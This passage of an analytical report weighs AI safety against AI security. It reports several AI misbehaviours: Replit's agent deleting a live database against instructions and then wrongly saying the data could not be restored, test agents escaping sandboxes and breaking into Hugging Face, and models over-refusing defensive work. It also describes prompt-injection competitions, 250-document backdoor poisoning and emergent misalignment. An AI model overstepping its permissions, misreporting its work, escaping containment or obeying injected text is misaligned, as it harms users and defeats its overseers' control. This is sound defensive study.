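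Not everyone in security favours secrecy. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that AI companies should make their best cybersecurity capabilities widely available, while monitoring for abuse. Saxe's reasons are that defenders outnumber attackers and can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and that attackers can already download open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones. This argument is about who should have powerful tools, so someone could accept it and still keep quiet about an unfixed flaw.

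Older industries offer precedents for separation. In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for flying them, while security measures include screening passengers and cargo, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting armed officers on flights. Nuclear negotiators have also treated safety and security as separate subjects, and countries developed different laws and ways of sharing information for each. But the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the two nuclear communities would benefit from working together more.

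Medical devices are a closer comparison, because they contain software that their makers sell to hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration's separate guidance on cybersecurity showed that a general duty to make a product safe had not been enough to make companies plan for attackers. This is a strong argument for naming security explicitly in the rules, but a weaker one for separate departments, because a safety team with an explicit duty to consider attackers might have planned for them equally well.

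### Why governance needs its own authority

None of these reasons applies well to governance, which has no technique of its own for finding a bad dose or an intruder. Governance is separate because somebody needs the authority to decide when security and safety disagree. Suppose the security team wants to cut off the assistant's access to patient records, and the safety team wants to keep it because the assistant gives better advice when it can check a patient's allergies. Both teams may be right about the facts. If the head of security decides, the hospital will probably leak fewer records and miss more allergies, because the head of security has to answer for leaked records.

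Merging the two technical teams would not solve this, because a team isn't entitled to accept a risk on patients' behalf just because it understands that risk best. The hospital would still need a decision-maker outside the merged team who could overrule it.

That person also has to know which team to ask. In *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company reports that regulators often put safety and security in one category. Most of the policymakers the lawyer had spoken to thought of alignment as some kind of security ideal. An official who thinks this could require strong protection against hackers and believe that it also dealt with harmful medical advice. The lawyer finds the distinction most useful for assigning responsibility, which is a weaker claim than that the two problems are always separate in engineering.

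### Failures that cross the boundary

In engineering, security and safety often aren't separate. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who takes control of a self-driving car and makes it crash. The takeover is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure, so a team that studied only one would miss part of what happened. The altered drug table is similar, since the intruder can affect the patient only through the assistant's advice.

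Safety flaws can also help attackers. Lin and colleagues note that someone could exploit a model's predictable biases to target disinformation, and that an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate through prompt injection. Attackers can exploit sensible caution too. If the assistant treats every mention of chest pain as urgent, as a careful doctor might want, someone could fill the emergency queue by sending it thousands of false reports.

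A repair in one field can create a problem in the other. Suppose that after an overdose, the safety team makes the assistant quote the drug table word for word. The advice becomes more reliable, but anyone who can edit the table now controls exactly what patients read. Similarly, an emergency off switch protects patients from a faulty assistant, but an intruder who reaches it can cause an outage or, worse, disable the switch before doing something else. The safety team needs security expertise to protect the switch, and the security team may not know how quickly doctors need to use it.

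Airliner cockpit doors are an example of features that each had a good reason but were dangerous in combination. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced the doors to keep hijackers out. Crew members could open them from outside with an emergency code in case a pilot collapsed, but a pilot inside could block the code in case a hijacker forced someone to reveal it. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

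Security and safety may also interact in a less obvious way during AI training. After AI agents refused a co-founder's instructions, simeon_c (2026) argued in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* that training models to resist every attempt at misuse can cause misalignment. On this view, a model that has learnt to withstand persistent, sophisticated pressure may treat anything remotely related to a forbidden subject as a threat. This is speculation from a single incident, and the post's comparison with human trauma goes well beyond the evidence. But if the effect is real, a team that measured only resistance to jailbreaks would record the training as a success.

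Divided teams can also miss risks. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation preoccupied with strong attackers may neglect cheap protections against accidents, while one preoccupied with safety may overlook what attackers could do. They searched one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to the security of AI. A word count is a crude measure, but the difference is too large to be explained by style. Divided teams could miss the fake bills at the hospital because security staff would find no intruder and safety staff would find no malfunction, so both could correctly report that their own part of the system was working.

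Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, so some people see the division as an accident of English. The distinction is not obvious to everyone, but speakers of those languages can still tell a leaking reactor from a stolen warhead. Qi and colleagues point out that if the United States proposed an agreement on "AI safety" and meant it to include security, a country used to separate talks on nuclear safety and nuclear security might be surprised by how much it covered. A joint programme therefore needs clear definitions at least as much as separate ones do.

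### The quarrel over the 2026 incidents

In 2026 the AI safety and cybersecurity communities argued publicly about whose explanation for a series of incidents was right. AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes a clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

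Many alignment researchers saw the incidents as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

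Many security practitioners blamed the incidents on carelessness. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributed them to preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. According to the article, the companies had also deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), one practitioner said that the leading labs' "fear-mongering is causing a collective eye roll" among people who know the subject.

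Part of the quarrel is about who gets heard. In September 2026 three prominent figures in the AI debate, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, briefed American senators on the dangers of AI. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that cybersecurity, forensics and incident response were not represented. The complaint is fair, since people who investigate break-ins for a living could have told the senators how they happen. But those investigators would not necessarily have been better judges of what more capable models might do. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", but declined to predict the future and said that alignment looked much harder than Dinaburg's own work.

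Anthropic has given both explanations. In July 2026, after finding three incidents in which test systems mistakenly had internet access, the company described them more as failures of operations than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The explanations are compatible, because somebody mistakenly left internet access available and the model used it when it should have stopped. Security staff are responsible for blocking that access and alignment researchers for changing how the model reasons, so a company that accepted only one explanation would fix only one of the problems.

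The incidents also make it hard to divide the fields by whether a human attacker is involved. Evan Peña of the security company Armadin told Axios about an agent taking part in a simple hacking exercise, in which it had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agent tried to break out of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, reasoning that the flag might be accessible from the system behind it. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to escape, so this was a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' definitions. But the agent was searching for weaknesses, as an attacker would, so whoever built the barrier needed to plan for the worst case, and a low rate of accidental failure would have offered little assurance.

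*For Policy's Sake* has the same problem. It defines AI security as protection from malicious people, yet its examples of security work include stopping agents from copying their own code to other computers, which an agent might do without any malicious person involved.

The comparison with attackers is stronger when there are many agents. Existing defences are designed for human adversaries, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that 10,000 agents working together would, at a certain point, "figure out a way". Agents also differ from the determined opponents security staff are used to, because they are inside the product the staff are protecting.

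In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took too few precautions and that the incidents were primarily about security. But they reject the idea that companies only need to apply 30-year-old methods. They argue that known techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that more capable agents will require new ones. They call work on these new techniques AI control, which means limiting what agents can do even if their alignment has failed. In their view, extra money would achieve more in control than in alignment.

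Kapoor and Narayanan also agree with the safety community that the need for action is urgent, and admit that they had been too confident companies would take basic precautions. This explains why they propose changes in how AI companies run themselves as well as technical research, since control techniques protect people only if companies install them. Their preference for control over alignment is persuasive for agents that people can still contain, but control systems have to keep improving as fast as the agents do, and they say they are only cautiously optimistic that this can happen.

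### How car makers divide the work

Car engineering shows how two disciplines can remain separate and still plan together. ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Another international standard, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in 2021 and covers cybersecurity.

A safety engineer starts with a hazard, such as the steering turning sharply without a command from the driver. The engineer rates how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how well the driver could control it. The three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, on a scale from A to D.

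A cybersecurity engineer starts with something worth protecting, such as the messages that control a car's steering. They work out what damage an attacker could do and by what route, then rate the impact and how feasible the attack is. The impact may be on safety, money, the operation of the car or privacy, so the analysis also covers the theft of location data, which could never cause a crash.

The difference between average and worst-case thinking affects how engineers rate risks. If a steering fault is dangerous only at high speed, a safety engineer can consider how much time the car spends on motorways, but an attacker can wait until the car is on one. The cybersecurity engineer therefore can't use the safety engineer's estimate of how often the danger arises, but can use the estimate of how badly people would be hurt. This is why the cybersecurity standard's guidance on rating harm to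 people draws on the safety standard's severity scale.

Since its 2018 edition, the safety standard has required organisations to keep up communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity teams. This matters most when the teams' requirements conflict. For example, car doors should unlock after a crash so that rescuers can get in, but stay locked against thieves at other times. A thief who can fake the crash signal can open the car, so the two teams need to work together to design the lock well.

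The same applies to messages inside the car. A brake message may need a checksum to detect electrical interference and an authentication code to detect tampering. But checking the code takes time, and the brakes have to respond within a fixed limit. The security engineer has to know that limit before choosing a code, and the safety engineer has to know what the car will do when a message fails the check, since ignoring the message could be as dangerous as obeying a false one.

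Car makers also found that two standards weren't enough. A camera can mistake a lorry for the sky even when no part is broken and nobody has interfered with it. A third standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a working system isn't good enough for the situation. The wrong paracetamol advice is the same sort of failure. This suggests that joint planning can work alongside a growing number of specialisms.

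The comparison with AI has limits. A car maker decides what a braking system is for, but people keep finding new uses for a language model. An AI system may also look for ways around its restrictions, which a steering system doesn't do. The hospital could still adopt the basic arrangement without waiting for a standard. The safety staff and the security staff would each keep a list of what might go wrong, using their own ratings, and jointly review any item that affected the other list. That would include the drug table, the off switch and the assistant's access to records, but not the wording of advice about a sore throat.

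### How much to join

Qi and colleagues disagree with Lin and colleagues about where to draw the line between safety and security, but both groups want separate aims within a common system for managing risk. The practical dispute is therefore about how much of the work to combine. Qi and colleagues ask organisations to state explicitly that they cover both safety and security. Lin and colleagues are more specific, recommending that developers consider both from the start of a design, test for both kinds of failure, respond to incidents jointly and bring in people from several disciplines.

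Some kinds of cooperation take little effort. The teams can share a list of the hospital's AI systems, agree on what their terms mean, and tell each other before changing something that both depend on. Joint reviews of incidents also seem well worth the time, because nobody knows at the start whether an intruder was involved. If one team spent a week establishing that an incident belonged to the other, important records could be gone before the second team began.

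Joint testing is also useful, as long as the results are kept separate. One group can run both ordinary questions and attacks through the assistant, and will probably learn something from comparing them. But the hospital needs to know both the risk to patients from ordinary questions and an attacker's chance of success, and combining the results into a single score would hide both. If 1,000 ordinary questions produced no dangerous answers and one attack out of ten succeeded, the combined failure rate would be about 0.1%, even though 10% of the attacks succeeded.

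Sharing one budget and one manager is riskier. The manager can move people to the most urgent problem more easily, but will usually understand one field better than the other. Attacks can also make dramatic news, while a slightly biased triage rating may go unnoticed for years, so spending could shift towards security without anyone deciding that it should. A separate minimum budget for each field would reduce that risk.

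The opposite danger is drawing the boundaries too firmly. *For Policy's Sake* acknowledges that the same engineers often work on safety and security at once, and that strict categories can discourage cooperation. An engineer who makes a model more robust may be doing both kinds of work, and having to record it as only one would waste time.

The right arrangement also depends on an organisation's size. A large AI company can afford specialists whose only job is to attack its models. A rural clinic with two technical staff can't have separate teams, and its director will probably approve whatever they set up. But those two people can still test the assistant once with mistakes patients commonly make and again with tricks an attacker might try, and record the results separately.

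## Whether safety work also brings security

Researchers can test whether training a model to behave well also makes it resist attackers. If it did, the hospital could pay for safety work and get much of its security at no extra cost, which would weaken one reason for having separate teams.

An optimist would expect safety work to make models more secure as well. A model that has learnt to act in its user's interest should ignore a stranger's instruction to email out a patient's record, because obeying would harm the user. Models that score better on ordinary tests of behaviour should then also score better under attack, and a new version that improves one score should usually improve the other. A sceptic would expect the two scores to move separately, because ordinary training lowers the average harm while an attacker looks for the worst case, and would expect resistance to come mainly from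 work aimed at attackers.

A loose correlation between safety and security scores would not show that safety work also brings security, since a company that spends heavily on one problem may also spend heavily on the other. The most informative results are therefore those where a model does well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Public competitions

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, offered $40,000 in prizes to members of the public who could hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent a harmless job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and let the participant control one piece of the material the agent read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only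 if the agent took a particular harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attack. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

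More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on an advanced science test and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Which developer made the model mattered more, and the Claude and GPT models resisted attacks best.

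*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. It also found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. But neither competition compared resistance with how the same models treat ordinary users. The differences between developers fit both predictions, because a company that works hard to train its models to behave well may also work hard to train them to resist attack.

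In the earlier competition, participants got an agent to break its rules in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to it directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Safety training has largely taught models to refuse people who ask for something harmful, and that training seems to have carried over poorly here to requests inside an email or a web page. Participants chose which attacks to try, so some of the gap may have other causes.

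### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, attackers could study each defence and keep adjusting, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition for human attackers, covering ten models and five defences. The rule for a successful attack was stricter than in their automated tests. The agent had to carry out the attacker's task and also finish its user's task, so an attack that only confused the agent did not count.

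These results are about security work, but they bear on the optimist's prediction. A fixed list of old attacks is like an ordinary safety test in that the inputs don't change in response to the defence. If resistance to known attacks predicts resistance to new ones so poorly, good behaviour towards people who aren't attacking should predict it even less well.

### One company's models on both kinds of test

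A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers ordinary behaviour and resistance to attack for several models, which allows a direct comparison.

Anthropic measured ordinary behaviour by sending the models clearly harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages and counting how often the answer gave no help with the harm. It measured resistance by testing web-browsing agents with attacks that professional testers had prepared against an older model. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios and then had 200 tries at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures below exclude the effect of Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection.

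| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Attack success, browsing | Attack success, first automated attacker | Attack success, stronger automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 2.6% | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 6.0% | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the two kinds of score moved in opposite directions. The share of harmful requests that got some help rose from 3.1% to 5.3%, while attacks succeeded less often in every column. The drop in attack success was even larger on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, where an attacker with 15 tries had a 6.5% chance of success against Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1.

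The decline in harmlessness is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked down discouraged drug use but included some practical detail. On Anthropic's website, where the company gives the models written safety instructions, both scored 99.5%.

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show the difference more clearly. Their harmlessness scores differ by about a third of a percentage point, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of tries against Opus 5 and 19% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models. The better-behaved model was therefore much easier to hijack, and a hospital choosing on behaviour alone would have picked the less secure one for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

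Even the ranking of models by resistance to attack can depend on the attacker. Opus 5 did more than three times better than Fable 5.1 against the first automated attacker, but Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger one.

Good behaviour in a model covers several things that training can improve separately, and in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only some of them improved alongside resistance to prompt injection. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 and had the best scores of any model so far on the company's broad audit of misaligned behaviour. But the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that its harmlessness score was slightly lower than Opus 5's, and that as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

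Work aimed directly at attackers has a better record. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models before release. OpenAI then used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, the new model failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. The two models differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement, but the result fits the sceptic's prediction.

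### A safeguard that helped the attacker

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered many of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, which explains Fable 5.1's results against the stronger attacker. Anthropic worries that criminals will use its best models for hacking, so it uses a classifier, a program that sorts requests by type, to detect dangerous requests and send them to Opus 4.8. In the coding scenarios, this happened with about 64% of requests.

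None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successful attacks came through the older model, Opus 4.8. Since the overall success rate was 57%, attacks must have succeeded in nearly nine in ten of the requests that reached Opus 4.8. A measure against malicious users had therefore given outsiders a weaker model to attack.

This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack on its own, because the classifier chose which requests to hand over and may have left Fable 5.1 with the weakest attacks. The handover also did no harm on the competition benchmark, where attacks rarely succeeded against either model and did so at about the same rate.

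The same arrangement affected ordinary behaviour. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with the handover looked slightly less aligned than Fable 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that it would have refused. A team responsible only for misuse could have recorded the classifier as a success, since it caught everything in Anthropic's test set of harmful cyber requests. To notice the side effects, someone had to run the injection tests and the alignment audit on the whole product, including the older models.

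### How security failures can cause misbehaviour

Security also affects safety. Data poisoning is an attack on integrity, but the resulting model may behave dangerously. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

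Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each model. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

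For the largest model, 250 documents were less than 0.0002% of the training text. Almost anyone can publish 250 web pages, whereas an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to publish as much text as a small library holds.

The largest model in the experiments is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour compared with quietly leaking records. The attacker must also get the documents into the training data and past any filters the developer uses. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Fine-tuning is closer to what a hospital might do with its own data.

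Ordinary safety tests don't reveal a backdoor, so the developer has to control what enters the training data, which is security work. Otherwise, the safety team will certify a model that an outsider has altered.

Betley and colleagues reported a stranger connection in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on thousands of answers to programming requests that contained code with undisclosed security flaws. The training data contained nothing about people, ethics or AI, yet the models sometimes responded to unrelated questions with malicious advice or arguments that AI should dominate humans. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o fine-tuned on the insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

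*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not appear in two control groups. In one, the training code was secure, and in the other, it was insecure but the request said it was for teaching. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the answers treating the user badly.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. A hospital that fine-tuned its assistant on old transcripts full of wrong doses might therefore get a model that also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to dosing. However, the researchers used consistently harmful examples, and real transcripts would be mixed.

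The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the affected models still gave acceptable answers to most questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless training examples could largely undo the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the effect occurs because the new training wears away the earlier safety training.

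Learning one bad habit can make a model worse in general, but the experiments don't show that learning good habits makes it better in general, including under attack. Training on secure code left the models roughly as they were, and nobody in these studies measured whether it made them harder to hijack.

### What protection costs

Safety and security can also conflict. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person wants to fix the flaw or exploit it, and a model that refuses both requests hinders legitimate defenders. This happened when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff respond to the break-in.

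Anthropic tried to solve this for Fable 5.1 by looking at which form of a program the user has. It allows searches for flaws in source code, the readable form that a program's owner normally holds, and blocks many searches in finished programs, which an outsider is more likely to have. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it accepted some wrongly blocked requests to get a wider safety margin.

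The safeguards also affect people whose work has nothing to do with security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a programmer's blog, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the tasks had no cybersecurity content. Because the model is the same, the difference is an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance.

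Refusing more malicious requests can make a model less useful, but how much less varies. In one of Anthropic's tests, which used 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate ones, Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, but Sonnet 5 helped with only 96.9% of the legitimate ones, while Mythos 5 helped with 99.0%. Better training or a better filter can sometimes improve one of these rates with little loss in the other.

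The same may be true of training models to resist attack. NIST warned in its 2025 catalogue of attacks that such training can make a model less accurate. OpenAI now describes the model it trained with GPT-Red as "robust while still being highly capable". This suggests that the loss can be small, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so.

Openness creates a different conflict, because auditors need to see attacks to check a company's claims, but attackers could use them. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so publishing them would have put almost every product at risk. They published the test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on a Qwen model and failed on every closed model. Each company received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received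 everything.

This was a sensible compromise, but it has two drawbacks. An independent auditor must ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark and then trust the result. The published attacks also still work on the Qwen model, so its users face a risk that customers of the closed models don't. The organisers of the 2025 competition made a similar choice by keeping their leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test.

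### What these tests cannot show

The best test would be to give half the copies of one model ordinary safety training, with nothing aimed at attackers, and then attack both halves. None of these studies did this. They compare finished models that differ in size, data and purpose. Such comparisons can show that good behaviour doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, as with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but they can't show that it contributes nothing.

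The success rates are also poor estimates of how often real attacks work. Participants in Gray Swan's late 2025 competition could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing the hospital would have to guess. But the participants had only one turn each, and a real attacker might have several. The methods are becoming more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, notes that Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026 and has since opened a contest against agents in the form that companies sell.

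Scores for ordinary behaviour have their own weakness, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that influence a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this makes the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much. If models behave better when they think someone is checking, comparing safety scores with attack results could mislead in either direction.

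A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may still prevent most accidental harm. If the hospital's dose filter catches 95% of 200 dangerous approvals a year, ten get through. But an attacker who can make 200 different attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, is almost certain to succeed at least once.

A real example comes from Anthropic's results for a second kind of protection, which inspects whatever an agent reads for signs of hidden instructions. This cut the stronger automated attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% of tries to 13%. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 tries fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The protection therefore makes people much safer from an occasional malicious web page but helps very little against a patient attacker who has singled them out.

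### How much carries over

Safety and security teams can share testing methods. A simulated inbox, a program that checks what the agent did and a second model that judges its answer can all be used to test for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red can also look for failures that an honest user might encounter. Building separate versions for each team would waste money.

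The results carry over much less. A high harmlessness score does not show that a model will resist prompt injection, nor does a low rate of successful attacks show that it gives good advice. The evidence for this comes mainly from one company's models, and Opus 5.5 shows that a developer can improve some kinds of behaviour and resistance to attack together, though it took separate tests to establish this.

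Damage seems to spread between safety and security more easily than protection does. A few hundred planted documents can corrupt a model whose safety training was otherwise sound, and fine-tuning on insecure code can undo some of that training. No comparable result has yet shown that good behaviour alone makes a model secure. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier for both safety and security results, and for tests of the product its patients will use, including any older model that answers when a filter intervenes.

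## Who is responsible for misuse and for agents that cause harm without an attacker

Suppose the hospital's supplier passes every test and the assistant still harms someone. Stopping the harm, repairing its cause and answering to the person harmed may be the responsibility of three different people. The hospital should work out who they are before an incident, because afterwards everyone has a reason to prefer a rule that makes someone else responsible.

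The hospital could divide the work by intent, as Lin and colleagues do, or by whether the system or the outside world needs protection, as Qi and colleagues do. It could also assign responsibility to whoever had the authority to permit, limit or stop the act, regardless of what caused it.

### Jailbreakers and criminals

A user who poses as a doctor to get advice on a lethal dose intends to get past a guardrail, so the intent rule assigns the case to security. But the user could be a curious student, or someone thinking of suicide who needs help that security staff can't provide. The protection rule assigns the case to both security and safety, because security protects the guardrail as part of the system, while safety protects the user from harm.

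The authority rule gives the most useful answer. The supplier trained the model to refuse, so it has to repair the guardrail. The hospital chose to let patients use the model, knowing that some would try to trick it, so the hospital has to decide what happens when the guardrail fails again.

Responsibility for malicious use is harder to assign, because the model may be working as its developer intended. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and reported in November that a few of the attempts had succeeded. The attackers had divided the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. The campaign therefore involved a jailbreak as well as misuse, though the fraudster who used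 the hospital's assistant to write fake bills didn't need one.

The intent rule correctly places the blame on the spies, but it doesn't settle who should do the work of stopping them. Under the protection rule, the victims had a security problem because strangers were in their computers, and Anthropic had a safety problem because its own system was intact and was hurting outsiders. The authority rule adds a duty that the other two miss, which is that a provider must use a power only it has, even when a criminal is to blame. Only Anthropic could see what the accounts were doing across all the targets and close them, as it did.

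### The deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that markets its tools to people who can't program. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

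Under the intent rule, this was a safety failure because there was no attacker. Under the protection rule, it looks like a security failure because the agent destroyed the system's data and made the application unusable, which a security specialist would recognise as losses of integrity and availability.

Under the authority rule, it matters most that Lemkin had the right to forbid changes but couldn't enforce the ban, because it was only a text instruction that the model could fail to follow. Replit controlled the agent's permissions and had let it alter live data. Lemkin did choose to experiment with an agent on a real database, but a customer who can't program is poorly placed to judge that risk. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a standard security measure that was also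 the best remedy for this accident.

The three rules agree least about cases without an attacker:

| Case | Intent | What needs protection | Who had authority | Where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model | Security, although the user may mean no harm | Security for the guardrail, safety for the user | The developer that set the restriction and the organisation that deployed the model | Over whether to treat the user as an attacker or as someone at risk |
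| A criminal or state group uses a working model | Security, because the harm is deliberate | Security for the victim, safety for the model's provider | The group for its crime, the provider for continued access | Over whether the provider has a duty when its own system is intact |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Safety, because nobody meant harm | Security, because the system lost its data | Replit, which controlled the agent's permissions | Over which team should lead |
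| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Safety if only people's intentions count | Security at both companies, and safety for outsiders | OpenAI, which could stop or restart the test | Over almost everything except OpenAI's responsibility |

### How often intent settles the matter

The MIT AI Risk Repository gives a rough idea of how widely the intent rule applies. Slattery and colleagues launched this database in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier lists and classifications. They coded each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

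They coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The other 27% didn't fit either category, usually because the intent was unclear in the original source. A manager who sorted the list by intent alone would have no answer for more than a quarter of it. The list covers risks that people have written about, not incidents, so the figures can't show how often intent is unclear after something goes wrong, as it would be when staff first find a doubled limit in the drug table.

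Even a clear code for intent may not identify the right team to investigate. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI system is pursuing it. A thief who steals records and a model that deliberately deceives its developer would both count, but they need different investigators. Their repository therefore codes the cause separately from the intent. An incident with people and agents on the same side can be coded as intentional or unintentional, depending on whose goal the investigator considers.

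### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused such an incident in July 2026. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and an internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, that it never intended to release. It had turned off safeguards that its customers' models have, to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

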